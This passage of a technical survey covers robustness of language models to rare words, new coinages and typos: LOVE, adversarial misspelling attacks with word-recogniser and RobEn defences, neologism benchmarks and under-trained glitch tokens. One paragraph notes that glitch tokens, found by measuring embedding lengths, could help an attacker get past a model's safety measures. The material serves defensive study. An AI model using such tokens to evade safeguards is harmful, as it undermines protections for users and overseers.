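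Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and reaches 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.07. The loss is small when the correct word's term makes up most of the denominator.

Suppose LOVE's vector for *mispelling* has a similarity of 0.8 with the correct word, 0.6 with *dispelling* and 0.1 with an unrelated word. In the loss, the term for *dispelling* is about 6% as large as the correct word's, and the unrelated word's term is only 0.005% as large. Nearly all the training signal comes from incorrect words with high similarity, which a random batch would seldom contain. Chen and colleagues therefore add three "hard negatives" for each word, which are words with similar spelling but different meaning, such as *dispelling*.

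There are five kinds of augmentation. Four imitate typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, inserting one, or replacing one with a letter from an adjacent key, and each applies to 7% of training examples. The fifth replaces the word with a synonym in 36% of examples, and the remaining 36% are unchanged. The synonyms are included because spelling alone would never bring two differently spelled words together.

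### Putting LOVE into BERT

BERT always has vectors for a word, because WordPiece can split the word into smaller pieces. Chen and colleagues count a word as OOV whenever WordPiece splits it. They replace the vectors of its pieces with a single vector from LOVE before BERT's attention layers. To make the new vectors compatible with BERT, they train LOVE on the rows of BERT's embedding table that stand for whole words. This version of LOVE has 16 million parameters, compared with BERT's roughly 110 million.

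The rule applies to correctly spelled words that WordPiece splits, such as *misspelling*, and misses any typo that produces another whole word in the vocabulary.

The main tests were classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST2) and finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text (CoNLL-03). A program added typos that imitate the errors of text-scanning software. SST2 scores are percentages of correct answers, while CoNLL-03 scores run from 0 to 100 and account for both missed and wrongly marked names.

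| Words with typos | None | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | | | | |
| fastText | 82.3 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| fastText + LOVE | 82.1 | 79.8 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| BERT | 91.5 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 60.1 |
| BERT + LOVE | 91.5 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
| **Names in news** | | | | | | |
| fastText | 86.4 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 63.4 |
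| fastText + LOVE | 86.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| BERT | 91.2 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT + LOVE | 89.9 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 78.3 |

Chen and colleagues report average gains on noisy text of 1.4 points for BERT and 6.8 for fastText, but those averages include the two clean columns. On the noisy columns alone, the gains are about 1.7 and 8.3 points.

Adding LOVE lowered BERT's score by 1.3 points on clean news text and by 1.5 points when 10% of words had typos, although the paper describes LOVE as leaving the original abilities intact. This may be because LOVE also replaces the pieces of correctly spelled rare names. In a test on film reviews, a single typo per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 77.2%, and LOVE raised it to 81.4%. It is unclear why one typo per sentence did more harm in this test than typos in 10% of words did in the table.

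All these tests used random typos. Chen and colleagues took their four typo augmentations from earlier work on defence against attacks, but they did not search for the most harmful typo as an attacker would, so their results do not measure accuracy under attack.

### What the size and the design bought

LOVE can also replace fastText entirely, using 6.5 million parameters instead of more than 900 million, but with some loss of quality. Across eight tests of word similarity and grouping, LOVE averaged 49.7, compared with 55.9 for fastText, 43.7 for Bag of Subwords and 33.2 for Mimick. At finding names in clean news text, LOVE's vectors scored 78.6 and fastText's scored 86.4. When 70% of the words were corrupted, LOVE's scored higher, at 69.7 compared with 66.3.

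In the same comparison, a much simpler method replaced each corrupted word with the most similarly spelled of 20,000 common words and used that word's fastText vector. It beat LOVE on three of four corrupted datasets, including the news text (76.2 to 69.7). But it took 380 seconds per 10,000 words, while LOVE took 0.9, so much of LOVE's advantage is speed.

To find out which parts of LOVE matter, Chen and colleagues changed them one at a time:

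| Version | Rare-word similarity | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full LOVE | 42.2 | 81.4 |
| Letters only | 17.7 | 71.5 |
| Subwords only | 25.3 | 76.0 |
| Self-attention only | 36.9 | 78.7 |
| Squared distance as the loss | 34.5 | 76.0 |
| No hard negatives | 37.7 | 78.6 |
| No hard negatives or augmentation | 37.8 | 78.2 |

The mixed input made the biggest difference on rare words. Augmentation seems to have had almost no effect, but both tests in this table use clean text, so they don't measure how much the imitation typos helped with misspelled text.

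### Where spelling runs out

Fukuda, Yoshinaga and Kitsuregawa (2020), in *Robust Backed-off Estimation of Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings*, built vectors from whole known words instead of n-grams. Their system takes a weighted average of the vectors of known words inside the new word, such as *horse* and *cloth* in *horsecloth*, and known words with similar spellings. It handled compounds well but failed on *Kobani* (a town), *AccuRay* (a company) and *covfefe*. The letters of *Kobani* don't indicate that it is a town, so any method would have to learn this from the surrounding sentence or another source.

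Fukuda and colleagues also tested 1,514 real misspellings from essays by learners of English. Using the vector of the most similarly spelled known word worked best, with an average similarity of 44.5 (out of 100) to the correct vector, compared with 37.5 for their full system and 33.4 for Bag of Subwords. The full system did best on rare words. Copying a known word's vector works better for misspellings because the intended word already has a good vector, while a rare word has no existing vector to copy.

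Selby and colleagues added the missing context. Their method scores each candidate word by how close its spelling is to the word in the text and by BERT's estimate of how well it fits the sentence, then multiplies the two scores. When the task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, random edits to half the words lowered the score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 0.848 to 0.442. The method raised it to 0.793. Replacing each unknown word with the known word closest in spelling raised it to 0.766, so context helped only a little in this task.

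### New words in large models

Large language models have no UNK token and rarely lack training data for ordinary rare words. A word can still be new to them if people coined it after the model's training cutoff. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated each by its first known use, and asked 21 models to define them. The models saw each word either alone or in one real sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions, first for words from before the model's cutoff and then for later words.

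| Model (cutoff) | Word alone | With one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol (February 2026) | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11.1 / 1.1 | 31.4 / 15.3 |

On words from after a model's training cutoff, providing one sentence that used the word at least doubled every named model's score and more than quadrupled GPT-4o's. When asked only to choose which of four words filled a gap, the 13 proprietary models averaged 83.3% on these words. They can often work out roughly what a new word means from its use, even when they can't define it.

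The drop begins before the cutoff. Kim and colleagues followed five models year by year and found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Words that new would have had little time to spread through the training text.

Spelling still matters, much as it did for fastText. Without a sentence for context, the proprietary models defined 37% of institutional terms, most of which are strings of familiar nouns, but only 27% of colloquial words. Half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations, which drop most of what a model could have used to guess the meaning. For example, 갑분싸 ("sudden awkward silence") keeps one syllable from each of three words. Context also helped in Polish. *NeoN* (2025) asked two models to define 81 words that a dictionary had registered in 2024, and both did best with five example sentences, the most it tried.

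Some new words are old words with a new meaning, so any method that looks for unfamiliar spelling will miss them. Both KoAGE and *KoNeoBench* (2026), a Korean test built from news articles, leave these out because it is hard to tell when a new meaning first appeared. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 of them among its 4,759 Chinese expressions. One is the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 correctly explained 54.94% of these 850 and 49.10% of newly formed words, so new meanings were no harder for it.

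Over the whole collection, GPT-5.1 scored 50.89%, and the best of 18 models, Kimi-K2.5, scored 67.74%. The gap was widest for expressions that play on Chinese sounds or characters, such as *yyds*, the initials of a phrase for "forever legendary". Zhao and colleagues did not separate the expressions by date, so the scores combine recall from training with inference of unfamiliar meanings.

### Tokens with an untrained vector

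A token can also be in the vocabulary and still be almost new to the model. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that was frequent in the first collection, such as the username *SolidGoldMagikarp*, gets its own row in the embedding table but may hardly ever appear in the second. BPE creates more of these tokens because it keeps the intermediate results of its merges. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains *TheNitrome*, which was a step in building *TheNitromeFan*.

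*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a way to detect under-trained tokens from a model's weights alone. In many models, a token's row in the input embedding table changes only when the token occurs in the training text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly. The rows of neglected tokens therefore stay short or shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by the length of their vectors, or by a related measure for models that use one table for both input and output. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

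Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed, including 556 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Only 10 tokens failed in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the same text the model was trained on. In OLMo, which reused that tokenizer with other training data, 178 failed.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found far more faulty tokens with a broader test, which counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its letters. By this measure, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary is faulty, as is 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026. Many of these tokens are probably well trained, since counting letters is hard for a model that receives tokens rather than letters. But some failures affect ordinary use. When asked about *fortawesome*, one model described a game about building forts, but when asked about *fort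 awesome*, it correctly described a library of icons.

GlitchPatch replaces a badly trained "glitch" token with several well-trained ones that spell the same text, whereas LOVE replaces several subwords with one new vector. GlitchPatch tests alternative splits of each glitch token in advance and swaps in the best one whenever the token occurs. It leaves the tokenizer unchanged, because deleting the merge that creates a glitch token does not work well when longer words need that token. For example, the tokenizer cannot build *Infrastructure* without *rastructure*. Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens without harming any normal ones, and lowered the average share of glitch tokens from 14.88% to 2.27%.

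That may be enough for accidents, since most of these strings are rare in ordinary text, but an attacker can search for them. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could help someone get past a model's safety measures, and anyone who can download a model can measure the lengths of its vectors. In a vocabulary the size of Llama's, 2.27% is still about 2,900 tokens to try.

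## A word recogniser placed in front of a classifier

The tests of charCNN and LOVE used random typos. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) searched for a typo they could add to each sentence to make the classifier fail. Outside research, spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, and internet users have done it to get past censors. The paper's defence leaves the classifier and its vectors unchanged and adds a separate program, the word recogniser, which corrects the text before the classifier receives it.

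### Trying every edit

The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter from an adjacent key. It cannot change the first or last letter of a word, or edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters. For a one-edit attack, a program tries every permitted edit in the sentence until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Because this search is exhaustive, the attack accuracy for one edit is also the robust accuracy.

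Trying every pair of edits would take too long, so the program keeps the single edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and then tries every edit to the remaining words. This search can miss a harmful pair, so true robustness to two edits may be lower than reported.

The main task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT, which had recently set records on many language tasks, and three smaller classifiers that used the same kind of recurrent network with different inputs. These are the percentages of reviews each one labelled correctly without any defence:

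| Classifier's input | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and letters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Letters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

Two edits were enough to push all four below the roughly 50% that guessing would score. Human readers still saw the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

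### Why letters helped the attacker

A typo usually turns a word into UNK for a word-level classifier, which erases the word, while a character-level model still receives most of its letters. Those letters help against random noise. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that a character-level model held up better under random letter changes than subword models did. Under attack, however, the word-level classifier held up best, because an attacker can create fewer different inputs for it.

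Under these rules, an attacker can swap the inner letters of *beautiful* in 6 ways, drop one in 7 ways and add one in 201 ways, not counting keyboard errors. A word-level classifier maps nearly all of these 214 spellings to UNK, so the attacker can remove the word from the review but do little else with it. For BERT or a letter-based classifier, almost every spelling is a different input, and the attacker needs only one to produce the wrong label.

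The results for single kinds of edit fit this explanation. An attacker has few ways to swap letters but many ways to add them, and BERT's accuracy was 64.1% when the attacker could only swap letters and 46.2% when the attacker could only add them. The word-level classifier's accuracy hardly depended on the kind of edit, at 64.3% for swaps and 60.0% for additions. The comparison between classifiers is weaker evidence, because BERT has a different architecture from the other three and the letter-based classifier was the weakest even on unaltered text, so both may have been fragile for other reasons.

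### How the recogniser works

The recogniser comes from Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. They took the idea from research on how people read scrambled words. In a 2006 eye-tracking experiment they cite, readers' eyes rested on each point for an average of 236 milliseconds in normal text, 244 when the inner letters of words were out of order, and 259 when the letters at the beginning were.

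The recogniser therefore treats the ends of a word differently from its middle. Its input for each word is a vector in three parts:

$$x = [\,\text{first letter};\ \text{counts of the inner letters};\ \text{last letter}\,].$$

In the vector for *University*, the first part marks *U*, the last part marks *y*, and the middle part records two *i*'s and one each of *n*, *v*, *e*, *r*, *s* and *t*. With Pruthi and colleagues' 66 characters, the vector has 3 × 66 = 198 numbers. A recurrent network processes the sentence's vectors in both directions and predicts a word from a fixed vocabulary for each position. Pruthi and colleagues made a random edit to the words of film reviews and trained the network to predict the originals.

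Swapping two inner letters does not change the vector, so it cannot change the recogniser's output. However, as with meanChar, some different words also share a vector. Sakaguchi and colleagues' recogniser sometimes mistook *form* for *from* and *there* for *three*. In their tests it restored 99% of words with scrambled inner letters but only 86% of words with a missing letter, partly because removing a letter can produce another real word, as when *place* becomes *pace*.

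Those tests covered only words in the recogniser's own vocabulary, which has 10,000 words. The recogniser outputs UNK for many words outside it. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling these UNKs, which they call backoffs. The pass-through backoff keeps the word as typed, including any typo. The background backoff uses a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. The neutral backoff replaces UNK with the word *a*, which doesn't indicate whether a review is positive.

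### What the defence achieved

Pruthi and colleagues compared the recogniser with three alternatives. Data augmentation trained BERT further on an equal number of reviews with one random edit each. Adversarial training added reviews whose edits had fooled the current BERT, and repeated this until accuracy under attack stopped improving. The third alternative was an open-source spell checker, After the Deadline, which corrected the text before it reached BERT, as the recogniser did. The attacker could use all four kinds of edit.

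| Defence for BERT | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Training on random typos made BERT easier to attack, and training on harmful ones barely helped. Both versions of BERT had low error on their training examples but did not generalise to typos in other words. The recogniser also trained only on random typos, yet it protected BERT well against typos chosen by an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the recogniser learning the correct word for each typo, while a classifier learns only whether the whole review is positive.

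With the neutral backoff, BERT classified 88.3% of reviews correctly both before and after the swap attack. With pass-through, accuracy fell to 85.5%, because pass-through leaves the swapped letters in place whenever the recogniser outputs UNK.

The neutral backoff lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2 points. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 5 points, from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it replaced correctly spelled names, which matter when comparing two news sentences. Pass-through did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and it scored 84.5% after one edit, compared with 82.5% for neutral and 60.0% without a defence. This test had only 200 examples, so the 2-point difference between the backoffs after one edit is four sentence pairs.

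### Fewer mistakes but less protection

The background backoff made the fewest mistakes, getting 6.9% of words wrong when nearly every longer word had a typo, compared with 10.6% for the neutral backoff. But it protected BERT slightly less. After one edit, BERT's accuracy was 73.0% with the background backoff and 75.0% with the neutral one. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues defined sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can still create once the recogniser is in place.

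Let $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ be the altered versions of a sentence $s$, let $W$ be the recogniser, and let $V$ convert its output into the tokens or letters that the classifier receives. The sensitivity is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right],$$

where $\#_u$ counts the distinct items in the list.

Suppose a word has 200 altered spellings, and the recogniser restores 150 of them and outputs UNK for the other 50. With the neutral backoff, BERT can receive only two versions of the sentence, one with the right word and one with *a*, so the sensitivity is 2/200, or 1%. With pass-through, BERT can receive the right word or any of the 50 misspellings, so the sensitivity is 51/200, or 25.5%. A word-level classifier turns those 50 misspellings into UNK, so its sensitivity with pass-through is also 1%.

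The measured values, with all four kinds of edit allowed, were as follows. Accuracies are for one edit.

| Backoff | Word errors | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Sensitivity, word-level | Accuracy, word-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

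The best evidence that a recogniser's sensitivity affects the classifier's accuracy comes from comparing the pass-through and neutral backoffs, which have almost equal error rates. With BERT, their sensitivities and accuracies differ widely, while with the word-level classifier they have equal sensitivities and equal accuracies. The recogniser with the background backoff was the most accurate but protected the word-level classifier least.

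Three backoffs are a small sample, though, and one classifier does not fit the pattern. The classifier that used both words and letters scored 61.5% with pass-through and 59.4% with background, although pass-through has twice the sensitivity. The kind of mistake may matter as well as the number of possible outputs. A wrong guess by the background recogniser can put a misleading word into a review, whereas the neutral backoff's *a* only removes a word. Sensitivities are also hard to compare across kinds of edit, because the value can never fall below $1/n$. The neutral backoff has a sensitivity of 17.5% on swaps, where it always produces the same output, and 0.8% on additions, because a word has few possible swaps and hundreds of possible additions.

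### Letters inside the model

A recogniser discards the original spelling when it corrects a word, so the classifier cannot undo a mistake. *CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020) keeps the spelling and builds it into BERT. It gives each token two vectors. One comes from the embedding table as usual, and a small recurrent network computes the other from the letters of the whole input. Both pass through BERT's layers, and after each layer CharBERT mixes the two and separates them again. This adds 5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million.

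CharBERT also gets extra training on Wikipedia. A program drops, adds or swaps letters in 15% of the words, and the model must predict the original words from the letter-based vectors. Ma and colleagues compared it with AdvBERT, an ordinary BERT given the same amount of extra training on the same data, and with BERT behind Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, which used pass-through. Each table cell gives the score on clean text, then on noisy text.

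| Model | Does this sentence answer the question? | Names in news | Finding answers in a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 / 63.4 | 91.2 / 60.8 | 76.3 / 50.1 |
| AdvBERT | 90.8 / 75.8 | 90.7 / 71.5 | 76.6 / 52.4 |
| BERT + recogniser | 84.0 / 76.1 | 82.5 / 67.8 | 63.5 / 55.2 |
| CharBERT | 91.7 / 80.1 | 91.8 / 76.1 | 78.6 / 56.3 |

CharBERT had the best score in every column. The recogniser started from much lower scores but lost less to noise on all three tasks, contrary to Ma and colleagues' claim that CharBERT lost the least. Most of CharBERT's robustness came from training on misspelled words. Without that training, its score on noisy text in the first task fell from 80.1 to 68.3.

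A program created the noisy text by making one random edit in each word of four or more letters (only in the questions, for the last task). Ma and colleagues call this an attack, but the program didn't search for harmful edits, so the table measures resistance to heavy accidental noise. Data augmentation failed against Pruthi and colleagues' search, so CharBERT's lead here is weak evidence that it would resist typos chosen to mislead it.

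The recogniser's losses of 7 to 13 points on clean text are far larger than any Pruthi and colleagues reported. This is probably because Ma and colleagues used a ready-made recogniser, while Pruthi and colleagues trained theirs on text from each task.

Ma and colleagues also measured something they call sensitivity. They compared the final vector $h(t_i)$ of each word with the vector $h(t'_i)$ of the same word in the noisy text, and averaged over $m$ words:

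$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(h(t_i), h(t'_i)\big)\right).$$

This score is 0 when noise leaves the direction of every vector unchanged, and 1 when it reverses every one. AdvBERT scored 0.041, BERT 0.061 and CharBERT 0.099, so the vectors of CharBERT, the most robust model, changed direction the most. Ma and colleagues present this result as a departure from Pruthi and colleagues' finding that low sensitivity is associated with robustness.

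The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Pruthi and colleagues counted how many different inputs an attacker can produce, and Ma and colleagues measured how far one random typo moves a vector. The neutral backoff, for example, moves the vector a long way when it replaces *beautiful* with *a*, but it makes the same replacement for every misspelling that the recogniser fails to identify, so the attacker gains only one new input. A large movement may be useful if it marks a word as misspelled and the later layers can use that information. Ma and colleagues suggest something similar, since CharBERT's training encourages it to represent misspelled words differently from correct ones.

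### Other misspellings and larger models

The recogniser did much worse on kinds of misspelling that were missing from its training. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, tested it on words spelled by sound, missing spaces and letters replaced with lookalikes. It corrected nothing in *To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass*. It also changed *A man ix riding* to *a man imax riding*, which suggests that it learned its vocabulary from film reviews. On clean sentences it introduced more errors than an ordinary spell checker or Keller and colleagues' own system, which combines edit distance with BERT's predictions from context. However, their system took 8 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.1 seconds for the recogniser.

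*NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) replaced the random typos in the training text with errors modelled on real ones. The same type of recogniser then corrected 76.0% of real misspellings in essays, mostly by language learners, up from 64.2%. Adding contextual representations from a pretrained language model raised this to 79.2%. Against a single typo chosen by an attacker, the added context raised the word-level classifier's accuracy from 63.2% to 64.0% but left the letter-based classifier's at about 51.5%. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the defence also depends on the attacker keeping to the rules about which edits are allowed.

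Correcting the input has not worked reliably for large language models either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put random typos in 10% of the words of yes/no reading questions and school mathematics problems, then ran a spell checker on the text before giving it to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. With keyboard errors, spell checking added about three correct answers per hundred on the reading questions and two on the mathematics. With swapped letters, it lost about one on the reading questions and four on the mathematics. These differences are small for tests of 100 questions, but they show no dependable benefit.

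Having the model repair the text itself was far riskier. On the reading questions with keyboard errors, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the answers depended on. Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that looks for damaged words and repairs only those. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time but made false repairs at a rate of 22% to 25%. It brought no significant gain in any of eight combinations of model and task.

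Some typos give a corrector no evidence of the error. If *48* becomes *84* in a mathematics problem, the result is still a valid number, and the rest of the text seldom reveals the original. Such errors did the most damage in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics tests, where the models got 77% of previously solved problems wrong when a swap affected a number, and 33% when it did not. Pruthi and colleagues' rules exempt anything shorter than four characters, so they would have protected most of these numbers.

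## Grouping words so that typos cannot change the answer

A spelling corrector has to guess which word the writer meant, and an attacker can exploit wrong guesses. Jones and colleagues' method, RobEn (robust encodings), avoids guessing by grouping words that share typos. It replaces every word in a group, and the typos of those words, with a single representative before the text reaches the classifier. If *at* and *aunt* are in the same group, an attacker can't change the classifier's answer by using a typo to turn one into the other, though the classifier also loses the ability to tell them apart.

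The attacker may put one typo in every word, under the same rules by which "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. The film reviews in the tests average about $10^{97}$ versions each, compared with 5 million when the attacker may change only two words, as in Pruthi and colleagues' tests. Nobody can test a system on $10^{97}$ versions of a review, so a guarantee has to come from the system's design.

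### From words to representatives

An encoding function $\alpha$ turns a sentence $x$ into a sequence of representatives, and an ordinary classifier $g$ labels that sequence, so the whole system computes $g(\alpha(x))$. The encoding function treats each word separately and ignores its context:

$$\alpha(x) = [\pi(x_1), \pi(x_2), \dots, \pi(x_L)].$$

To build $\pi$, Jones and colleagues divided 100,000 frequent English words into groups. Each group's representative is its most frequent word, so BERT, their classifier, still receives ordinary words. They fine-tuned BERT on encoded text for each task, but used the same groups for all tasks.

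If a string outside the list is a permitted typo of a listed word, $\pi$ returns the representative of that word's group. If several listed words qualify, $\pi$ uses the most frequent one. For example, *aet* could be *at* with an extra letter or *abet* with a letter missing, and $\pi$ treats it as *at*. Any other unlisted string becomes the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word. Because $\pi$ can't distinguish a misspelling from a correctly spelled rare word or name, a surname one letter away from a common word gets that word's representative.

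### Stability and fidelity

Good groups have to balance two aims. An encoding is stable if a word and its typos lead to few different representatives. Let $\rho(w)$ be the relative frequency of word $w$, and let $B_\pi(w)$ be the set of representatives that $w$ and its typos can lead to. The stability of a set of groups $C$ is

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|.$$

The best possible value is −1, which means that no typo of a listed word changes its representative. Putting all words in one group would achieve this, but the classifier could then not tell the words apart.

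Fidelity measures how well the encoding keeps words apart. Give each word its own vector $v_i$, with a one in that word's place and zeros elsewhere. Let $\mu_{c(i)}$ be the average vector of the group that contains word $i$, weighted by frequency. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2.$$

Fidelity is zero when every word has its own group. It falls only slightly when a rare word joins a common one, but a lot when two common words merge.

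Jones and colleagues illustrate the conflict with *at*, *aunt*, *abet*, *about* and *abrupt*. *At* and *aunt* share the typo *aut*, *at* and *abet* share *aet*, *abet* and *about* share *abot*, and *about* and *abrupt* share *abrut*. *At* and *about* have no typo in common, but *abet* links them. Their combined score is

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),$$

and they set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of film reviews. Suppose *at* makes up 70% of the occurrences of these five words, *about* 27%, *aunt* 1.5%, *abrupt* 1% and *abet* 0.5%. Three possible groupings then score as follows:

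| Groups | Stability | Fidelity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | −1.000 | −0.437 | −0.831 |
| *at, aunt, abet* and *about, abrupt* | −1.005 | −0.058 | −0.721 |
| Every word alone | −1.040 | 0 | −0.728 |

Using two groups gives the best combined score. *Abet* is then the only word whose typos lead to two representatives, and it is too rare to affect stability much.

The simpler of the two grouping methods, connected components, is based on stability alone. It links every pair of words that share a typo and puts all words joined by a chain of links into one group, so all five words end up together. The other method, agglomerative clustering, starts with each word in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises $\Phi$ most, and stops when no merger would raise it.

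### Checking every typo

Because $\pi$ treats words separately, the possible encodings of a sentence are the combinations of its words' possible representatives. If three words in "the movie was miserable" each had one possible representative and the fourth had two, all 431,842,320 versions would produce two encodings, and running BERT twice would check them all. This shortcut doesn't work for a word recogniser that uses context, because a typo in one word can change its output for the others.

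With agglomerative groups, 66% of the film reviews had only one possible encoding, as did an average of 46% of examples across all six tasks. Jones and colleagues counted the attack as successful, without checking, for the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 encodings, so their figure for robust accuracy understates the true value by less than 0.01 percentage points.

They could measure only attack accuracy for the other defences. Their attack changed one word at a time and kept the five most promising sentences at each step, but it tried only a few typos per word. These are the averages over six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests:

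| System | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computable |
| BERT + word recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| BERT + connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT + agglomerative groups | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

Even against this limited attack, the recogniser's robust accuracy was less than half the agglomerative system's. Changing four words in each input was enough to bring the agglomerative system down to 71.3%.

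### What the groups cost

The agglomerative system gives up 10.1 points on clean text, and the loss varies widely between tasks:

| Task | BERT, standard | RobEn, standard | Loss | RobEn, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 3.9 | 80.9 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 91.3 | 85.0 | 6.3 | 81.4 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.8 | 83.1 | 10.7 | 80.7 |
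| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 71.1 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 49.8 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 88.6 | 76.6 | 12.0 | 71.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? (MNLI) | 84.6 | 69.1 | 15.5 | 62.8 |

Scores fall least on the two tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, perhaps because a word that occurs in both texts gets the same representative in both, so the overlap between them remains. The score falls most on MNLI, which tests logical relations that often depend on a single word. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the robust accuracy is no better than guessing.

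In an example from *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023), RobEn encoded a report that Alex Trebek, host of *Jeopardy!*, was recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. It changed *Trebek* to *think*, *host* to *heart*, *minor* to *mother* and *Los* to *less*. A classifier may still recognise the topic, but it can no longer identify who was ill.

Some of this loss comes from the guarantee itself. Nguyen and Chen give the example "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend." The two sentences contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if a typo turns the second *Tom* into *Tim*. The attack rules permit that typo, and robust accuracy treats the original label as correct for every version. A system can therefore count as robust on this example only by treating *Tom* and *Tim* alike, which is wrong when both names are spelled correctly.

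Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Under attack, plain BERT loses at least 79.6 points, while RobEn's agglomerative version loses at most 4.8. Judged on average accuracy alone, RobEn is therefore better than plain BERT once attackers alter about 14% of inputs. Against the word recogniser, the threshold is below 6%, because the recogniser also lost 8 points on clean text in these tests. RobEn is hard to justify for occasional accidental typos.

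The loss in accuracy also depends on how many kinds of typo the guarantee covers. If the attacker may only reorder a word's inner letters, words need to share a group only when they have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same inner letters in any order, like *form* and *from*. Jones and colleagues grouped words this way and got 81.4% for standard, attack and robust accuracy, only 4.8 points below plain BERT's standard accuracy. The same kind of attack reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

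### Certified training by interval bounds

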